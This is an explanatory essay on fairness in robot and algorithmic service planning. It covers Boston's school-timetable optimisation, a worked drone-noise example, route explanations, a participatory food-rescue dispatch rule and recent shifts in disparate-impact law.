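In *My Fight With a Sidewalk Robot* (2019), Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user, describes an incident in which a robot's own navigation may have been at fault. She was crossing a busy road in Pittsburgh when a delivery robot stopped on the dropped kerb that she needed to get off the road. The University of Pittsburgh paused the robots' trial. A single incident doesn't show how often this happens. But the robot could have delivered equally quickly to every district and still blocked her way, because the harm came from where it waited.

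### Boston's school timetable

In Boston, an algorithm chose the plan for the city's schools, and equity was one of its objectives. In 2017, the public schools asked researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to improve the bus routes and then the school start times. *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) describes the method. The two problems are linked because one bus can serve three schools in a morning if they start at different times, but the district needs three buses if they all start at 8.30.

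The district also wanted teenagers to start later, since early starts cut into their sleep, and younger children to get home before dark. The new timetable would have cut the share of high-school pupils starting before 8 am from about three-quarters to about 6 per cent, and roughly halved the share of primary pupils finishing after 4 pm. Joi Ito wrote in *What the Boston School Bus Schedule Can Teach Us About AI* (2018) that whiter and richer schools had tended to have the more desirable start times, and that the algorithm distributed those times more evenly among racial groups.

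Because the district had a limited number of buses, starting high schools later meant starting many other schools earlier. Some primary schools would have started at 7.15 am and finished in the early afternoon, when many parents are still at work. The school board had unanimously approved the policy behind the timetable in December 2017. Families protested as soon as they saw the times for their schools, and the district withdrew the timetable before the end of the month.

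There are at least three explanations for the revolt, and they have different implications for the claim that fair planning takes more than optimising a metric:

- **Poor consultation.** The district had asked families about their general priorities, but they saw what those priorities meant for their own school only after the vote. Many people who want teenagers to sleep longer don't want their six-year-old to start at 7.15. On this explanation, the same timetable might have survived if families had seen the trade-offs earlier.
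- **Loss of advantage.** Families who already had convenient times stood to lose them. If they led the protest, the withdrawal preserved an unequal timetable, and the metric may have been fairer than the outcome of the politics.
- **Disruption for low-income workers.** A parent with flexible hours can adapt to a new timetable more easily than a cleaner on a fixed shift. The plan could give every racial group the same share of good start times and still cost poorer families more, because they would find it harder to change their working hours or pay for childcare.

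All three explanations probably played a part. Counting protesters would not distinguish between them, because the parents with the least flexible jobs are also the least able to attend a meeting. A survey of all families would be a better test if it recorded how far their school's times moved, their working hours and whether they objected. If objections depended mainly on losing a good start time, regardless of working hours, that would support the second explanation. If families with fixed shifts objected much more often to the same change, that would support the third.

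The third explanation points partly to a gap in the metric. An optimiser could penalise large changes, with more weight for families who would find them hardest, if the district collected the data and chose the weights. Poor consultation is harder to fix this way, because families may want a say in the trade-off even when the program has weighed their interests correctly.

Boston kept the improved bus routes, which the same researchers had planned. The district needed 50 fewer buses and saved about $5 million a year.

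## What designers have to settle besides the metric

Designers of a robot service make some of its fairness decisions before the planner runs, and others once they have seen its routes. What went wrong in the simulations and in city services suggests taking them in this order:

1. Name the benefit or burden. A delivery flight helps the customer and disturbs everyone it passes.
2. Choose whom to compare. Start from a map of the whole city, so that people outside the service area count too.
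3. Choose a principle of fairness, and a measure that cannot improve when some people lose and nobody gains.
4. Simulate the routes with real population data. Include a planner that has no fairness objective, to see how much the objective contributes.
5. Inspect characteristics that the planner did not optimise. In Oxford, a path planned for ethnic fairness was still skewed by age and gender.
6. Show the trade-offs in units that people understand, such as minutes of waiting or flights a day.
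7. Let people who answer for the service choose a plan and publish their reasons.
8. Monitor the service and revise the earlier choices.

Monitoring can show designers that they need to reconsider which groups to compare. Brandão and colleagues imagine a disaster team that programs its planner to be fair with respect to age and health, and later finds that the robot favours high-income neighbourhoods.

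### A worked example with delivery drones

A hypothetical company wants to fly groceries and medicine from a retail park to a suburb across town. It expects to make 300 deliveries a day, or 600 flights counting the return trips. The drones can cross one of three districts: Mill Lane, Riverside or Hillcrest.

The benefit is quick delivery, and the main burden is noise. Most customers live in the suburb, so people in the three districts would hear the drones but get few deliveries. The company could deliver to them too, but its drones lower parcels into gardens, and 70 per cent of Mill Lane's households live in flats. A comparison limited to households that can order would leave out most of the district. The company therefore counts every household in town and plans shared drop-off points.

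The fairness standard chosen for deliveries is a guaranteed minimum: every household must be within 300 metres of a place where a drone can deliver. The standard for noise is the number of flights over the busiest district, which should be as low as possible. Adding flights over one district without removing any elsewhere can never improve this measure.

The company simulates three plans and then checks the results by age, which it did not consider in the planning. Mill Lane has 8,000 residents and Riverside has 5,000, and a tenth of the residents in each are 65 or over. Hillcrest has 3,000 residents, half of them 65 or over. Suppose older residents are at home for 80 per cent of the flights and younger ones for 40 per cent.

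| | One route | Two routes | Three routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights a day over Mill Lane | 600 | 300 | 200 |
| Flights a day over Riverside | 0 | 300 | 200 |
| Flights a day over Hillcrest | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Average length of a flight | 5 km | 5.25 km | 5.67 km |
| Flights that the average older resident hears at home | 137 | 111 | 160 |
| Flights that the average younger resident hears at home | 131 | 106 | 80 |

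Three routes spread the flights equally across the districts and give the lowest maximum for any one district. But the average older resident would hear twice as many drones as the average younger one, and more than if every flight crossed Mill Lane. Two routes expose older and younger residents almost equally and are 7 per cent shorter, but they leave two districts with 300 flights a day each.

The company's engineers are poorly placed to choose, because they don't answer to the people living under the routes. The city council could decide after showing residents the table. Residents might suggest a plan that nobody simulated, such as using one district a day in rotation, so that each has 600 flights every third day and none in between. Each district would still average 200 flights a day, so a measure based on averages can't distinguish this rota from the three-route plan, although residents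 could.

Once the service starts, the company should publish its flights by district, the orders it turned down and the complaints it received. It should also check its guess about who is at home. The council should set any limit as a number of flights rather than a share, because a promise that no district will get more than a third of the flights would still hold if the service grew from 600 flights a day to 6,000.

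### The recommendations of 2020

Much of this procedure follows advice that Brandão and colleagues drew from their Oxford simulation. Researchers have since tried some of it:

| Theme | Recommendation | Work since 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Show how a route treats different groups, in terms that users understand | User studies of route explanations, though apparently none about fairness |
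| Human control | Let users pick the trade-off and add what they know, such as which buildings have collapsed | A user study of trade-offs between plans, without residents |
| Privacy | Protect group data, and keep a robot's movements from revealing it | Scrambling of personal details before a language model reads them; hiding what movements reveal seems untested |
| Verifiability | Prove that a route is fair, or how far it could fall short | Proofs for a search-and-rescue planner, but for speed of detection and not fairness |
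| Data | Give the planner accurate maps, population figures and known error rates | Population data in simulations of drone noise |

Brandão and colleagues measure fairness with the Jensen–Shannon distance, but doubt that users will understand it. For transparency, they suggest using the largest difference between any two groups' chances of being found. A rescue team can understand a gap of 12 percentage points more easily than a distance of 0.46. Brandão and colleagues also want planners to offer more than a switch that turns fairness on and off.

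A robot's movements can reveal personal information. Suppose a city announces that it plans its drone routes for age parity, and a drone makes a long detour to one isolated house. An observer could infer that someone from an under-represented age group lives there. Publishing the fairness rule makes this inference easier, so transparency conflicts with privacy.

Errors in the data can also affect groups differently. Brandão and colleagues cite research in which leading pedestrian detectors missed children considerably more often than adults. A drone that counted people with such a detector would undercount children, and monitoring based on its counts would repeat the error. Some useful data, such as figures on who uses each corridor of a hospital, did not exist in 2020.

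The most widely adopted idea is to simulate a service before building it, as Zhou and Brandão did for drone noise. Brandão and colleagues also wanted to use such simulations in workshops with residents and policymakers, who otherwise struggle to judge a technology that doesn't exist yet. There seems to be no published account of such a workshop on robot routes.

### Explaining a route

Researchers at King's College London and elsewhere have made more progress on explaining individual routes. In *Explaining Path Plan Optimality*, Brandão, Coles and Magazzeni (2021) consider a user who expected path B and wants to know why the planner chose path A. While an ordinary planner uses the costs to find the best path, their program starts with path B and finds changes to the map that would make it the best.

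If the drone company minimised only distance, a resident of Mill Lane might ask why the drones don't cross Riverside. The program could answer that they would if the Riverside route were more than half a kilometre shorter, perhaps because a no-fly zone had been lifted. In a user study, people found these explanations more satisfying than ones based on the paths' costs, and understood the planning problems better. Alsheeb and Brandão applied the idea to road navigation in *Towards Explainable Road Navigation Systems* (2023), where an explanation might be a speed limit, congestion or a closed road.

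These methods use shortest-path mathematics, which normally requires additive costs, so they would not work directly for most fairness measures. Explanations of trade-offs look more promising. In *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Brandão and colleagues, 2022), users could ask why a plan lacked some property, and the program named another property they would have to give up to get it. The researchers recruited 100 crowd workers for each of three planning tasks. Those who saw the explanations found better trade-offs than those who did not. For the drones, an explanation might be that sparing Hillcrest would put 100 more flights a day over each of the other districts.

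The crowd workers had no stake in the plans, so the result is weak evidence of how residents would react. A resident can understand why drones cross their street and still object, because the explanation assumes the planner's priorities, and the resident may disagree with those.

### A delivery rule written by the people it affects

Residents could also help set the priorities. The best-documented attempt involves human drivers rather than robots, but it involved a similar choice between short trips and fair ones. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. When a donor calls, a dispatcher picks a recipient and a volunteer drives the food there. Always choosing the nearest recipient would save driving but favour wealthier areas,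 where many donors are. In practice, a fifth of the recipients were getting 70 per cent of the donations, partly because dispatchers tended to remember the organisations they had used recently.

Over a year, 23 participants (one of them a couple) took part in building a rule for choosing recipients. They were the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and people who worked for recipient organisations. The method had four stages:

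1. Each participant saw 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose who should get the food. The recipients differed in travel time, size, poverty, income, access to fresh food and past donations.
2. For each participant, the program learned a list of weights, β. It scores a recipient with features x as βᵀx, which means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. The model assumes that people usually choose the higher score but sometimes make mistakes.
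3. Fifteen participants also wrote a scoring rule by hand and compared it with the learned one. Ten preferred the learned version and five their own.
4. For every new donation, each participant's model ranks all the available recipients. With m recipients, the one in place k gets m − k points, a voting method called the Borda rule. The program adds up the points and shows a dispatcher the top twelve, and the dispatcher makes the final choice.

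On 50 new pairs, the learned models correctly predicted between 56 and 94 per cent of a participant's choices, compared with about half by guessing.

All but one participant thought votes should depend on people's roles. On average, they gave staff 46 per cent of the voting power, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. The study included three staff members and eight people from recipient organisations, so each staff member had about five times as much influence as each person from a recipient organisation.

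Lee and colleagues then ran the rule on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with those of the dispatchers:

| | Dispatchers | Jointly built rule |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |
| Inequality of donations among recipients (Gini coefficient) | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Donations reaching the half of recipients that got the fewest | about 5% | about 20% |
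| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in the recipient's area | $42,255 | $40,275 |

The rule would have shortened the typical trip by about 11 per cent and spread donations much more evenly. Choosing recipients at random would have spread them more evenly still, with a Gini coefficient of 0.32, but would not have favoured poorer areas.

These results come from old records, not live use. The program took account of opening hours and the kinds of food each organisation accepted, but a real dispatcher may also have to deal with a recipient who says no or a drive that no volunteer wants. The comparison also doesn't show that participation caused the improvement. A program that ranks hundreds of recipients consistently has an advantage over a busy person relying on memory, and a formula written by one engineer, which Lee and colleagues did not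 test, might have done as well.

The evidence that participation taught people something is better. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but some volunteers gave recipients' needs just as much weight. Every participant said that including several groups increased their trust in the algorithm and the charity. But one volunteer lost some trust in the charity when she saw that its staff gave little weight to poverty and food access, which mattered most to her.

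### Objections to participation

Organisers can easily invite the wrong people. The people who ate the food had no models of their own because the charity had no contact details for them. Lee and colleagues relied on staff at the recipient organisations to represent them. All but one of the participants were white, and at least 14 had a university degree. A drone company would make a similar mistake if it consulted its customers and the shops but nobody under the flight path. It could instead choose residents at random from each district and pay them for their time.

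Voting can also leave a minority with less than its share of influence. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) analyses a method that averages everyone's preferences into a single model. Even when people report honestly, the minority wins a smaller share of the disputed cases than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the groups' views move apart. Suppose 30 per cent of people care only about poverty and 70 per cent only about distance. If the cases vary equally in both respects, the minority wins about 26 per cent of the disputed cases. If people exaggerate strategically and their reports settle into a stable pattern, the majority wins every disputed case.

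The Borda rule works differently, so these figures do not apply directly to the food-rescue charity. The charity's participants also had fairly compatible views. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the participants' choices in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* and found that they differed mostly in how strongly they felt, and less in what they favoured. Flight paths are a harder case, because fewer drones over Mill Lane mean more over Riverside.

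One remedy is to draw a participant at random for each decision and follow that person's model. A 30 per cent minority then decides 30 per cent of the time, and nobody gains by lying about their preferences. But the draw ignores how much people care. If nine residents slightly prefer a route past the bedroom of a tenth, who works nights, the draw will choose that route 90 per cent of the time. A limit on flights over any one house would protect the tenth resident better.

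Participation also takes time and money. Each person who finished the main sessions spent about four and a half hours on them. At the study's rate of $10 an hour, payments to participants probably came to around $1,000 in total, so most of the expense was the researchers' work over a year. That much time and money may be reasonable for a permanent service that affects thousands of people, but not for a robot that mops one corridor. Lee and colleagues accept that an organisation can set a rule by itself when it has a legitimate goal that nobody disputes, such as cutting volunteers' travel time.

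In an emergency there is no time to consult anyone, so people have to settle the rule beforehand. The food-rescue program took an average of five seconds to make a recommendation because it used models to predict the participants' votes instead of asking them each time. A fire service could likewise ask residents about hypothetical earthquakes and store the results. But answers people give in calm conditions may not suit a real disaster, so the rescue team needs the power to override the rule and a duty to explain its decision afterwards.

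### Group data and the law

A planner can't optimise for parity between groups without data on where their members live. Hiding that data protects privacy and can stop a robot from treating someone worse because of their age or ethnicity. But neither hiding it nor scrambling personal details before passing them to a language model reduces bias that works through location, as in Oxford.

An operator can keep group data away from the planner and give it only to an auditor, who could then report, for example, that older residents hear twice as many drones as younger ones. But the operator still has to change the routes, and if it keeps adjusting them until the audit looks right, it is using the group data indirectly.

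Using totals for small areas instead of individual records reduces the risk to privacy, though a total can identify people if only one household in an area belongs to a group. Merging areas solves this but hides differences between neighbourhoods. Fairly coarse totals are probably good enough for a service that flies over whole streets. A robot that chooses between two people in a corridor would need personal details, and the case against using them is much stronger there.

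As of December 2026, designers also face conflicting legal pressures. In Britain and the EU, the rules on indirect discrimination give them a reason to measure effects on groups. But data protection law in both places treats an identifiable person's ethnicity, religion or health as especially sensitive, so an operator needs a specific legal ground to use such data. Age and sex are not in that category, and anonymous census totals are not personal data. In the United States, more federal agencies have given up disparate-impact liability since the Department of Justice did so. The Department of Transportation's change covers decisions about where funded organisations put their facilities, which could include a drone depot. The Education Department dropped its rule in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), and KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate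 Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) covers the health department's change. Dickerson's *La. federal judge vacates EPA disparate impact regulations* (2026) reported in September that a judge had permanently barred two federal agencies from enforcing some disparate-impact requirements against Louisiana entities. Intentional discrimination is still illegal, and the Department of Transportation has also deleted a passage that authorised affirmative action without a finding of past discrimination. An American operator that uses race to balance its routes may now run a greater legal risk than one that ignores the imbalance.

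### Is this just a better metric?

A sceptic could say that the procedure only improves the metric. Designers get the metric's groups by choosing whom to compare, its formula by choosing a principle, and its weights by consulting residents. The planner then optimises the result, so on this view fair planning needs only a metric with enough terms.

Much of this is right. Measuring people's chances instead of their shares, ruling out levelling down and counting intersectional groups all correct real faults, and a programmer can put all three into a formula. Even a firm limit on harm can be written as a weight. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a program that maximises everyone's weighted welfare, Σ wₙUₙ, on condition that no person n falls below a floor bₙ. They prove that the best solution also maximises

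Σ (wₙ + ηₙ)Uₙ,

where ηₙ is an extra weight, above zero only for people whom the solution leaves exactly at their floor.

In the drone company's case, translating a limit into a weight loses the number of flights the council allows. Suppose the council allows at most 350 flights a day over Mill Lane. The shortest plan within the limit sends 350 flights that way and 250 over Riverside. The equivalent weight is half a kilometre per flight, which makes the 5 km route over Mill Lane count as 5.5 km, the same as the route over Riverside. But a limit of 100 or 500 flights would produce the same weight. With the weight alone, every split between the two districts scores the same, so the planner still needs the council's number.

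The proof also assumes that the program can blend any two outcomes. A fleet can do this by dividing its flights in almost any proportion, but a drone that makes only one trip after an earthquake cannot, so there may be no set of weights that leads to the fairest route.

The objection also leaves open who sets the weights and floors. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that these give power to whoever chooses them, but do not say who that should be. Adding a term for legitimacy to the formula wouldn't help, because the planner cannot increase legitimacy by choosing another route. That takes people to hold meetings, publish the flight records and answer complaints.

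A metric also covers only the concerns that people have already raised. A programmer could easily add a preference for quiet days, but optimising the average number of flights would not have revealed that residents wanted them. A sceptic can reply, reasonably in the case of the rota, that the consultation just produced a better metric. That reply is less convincing if residents want a say even when it would not change the route, as families may have done when Boston's school timetable appeared.

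An experiment could test how much residents care about who chose a flight plan. Researchers could show the same plan to two random groups of residents. They would truthfully tell one group that engineers chose it, and the other that a panel of residents had independently chosen it too. If both groups accepted the plan equally often, the sceptic's case would be stronger. If acceptance differed greatly, a planner that optimised only the route would miss something residents care about.
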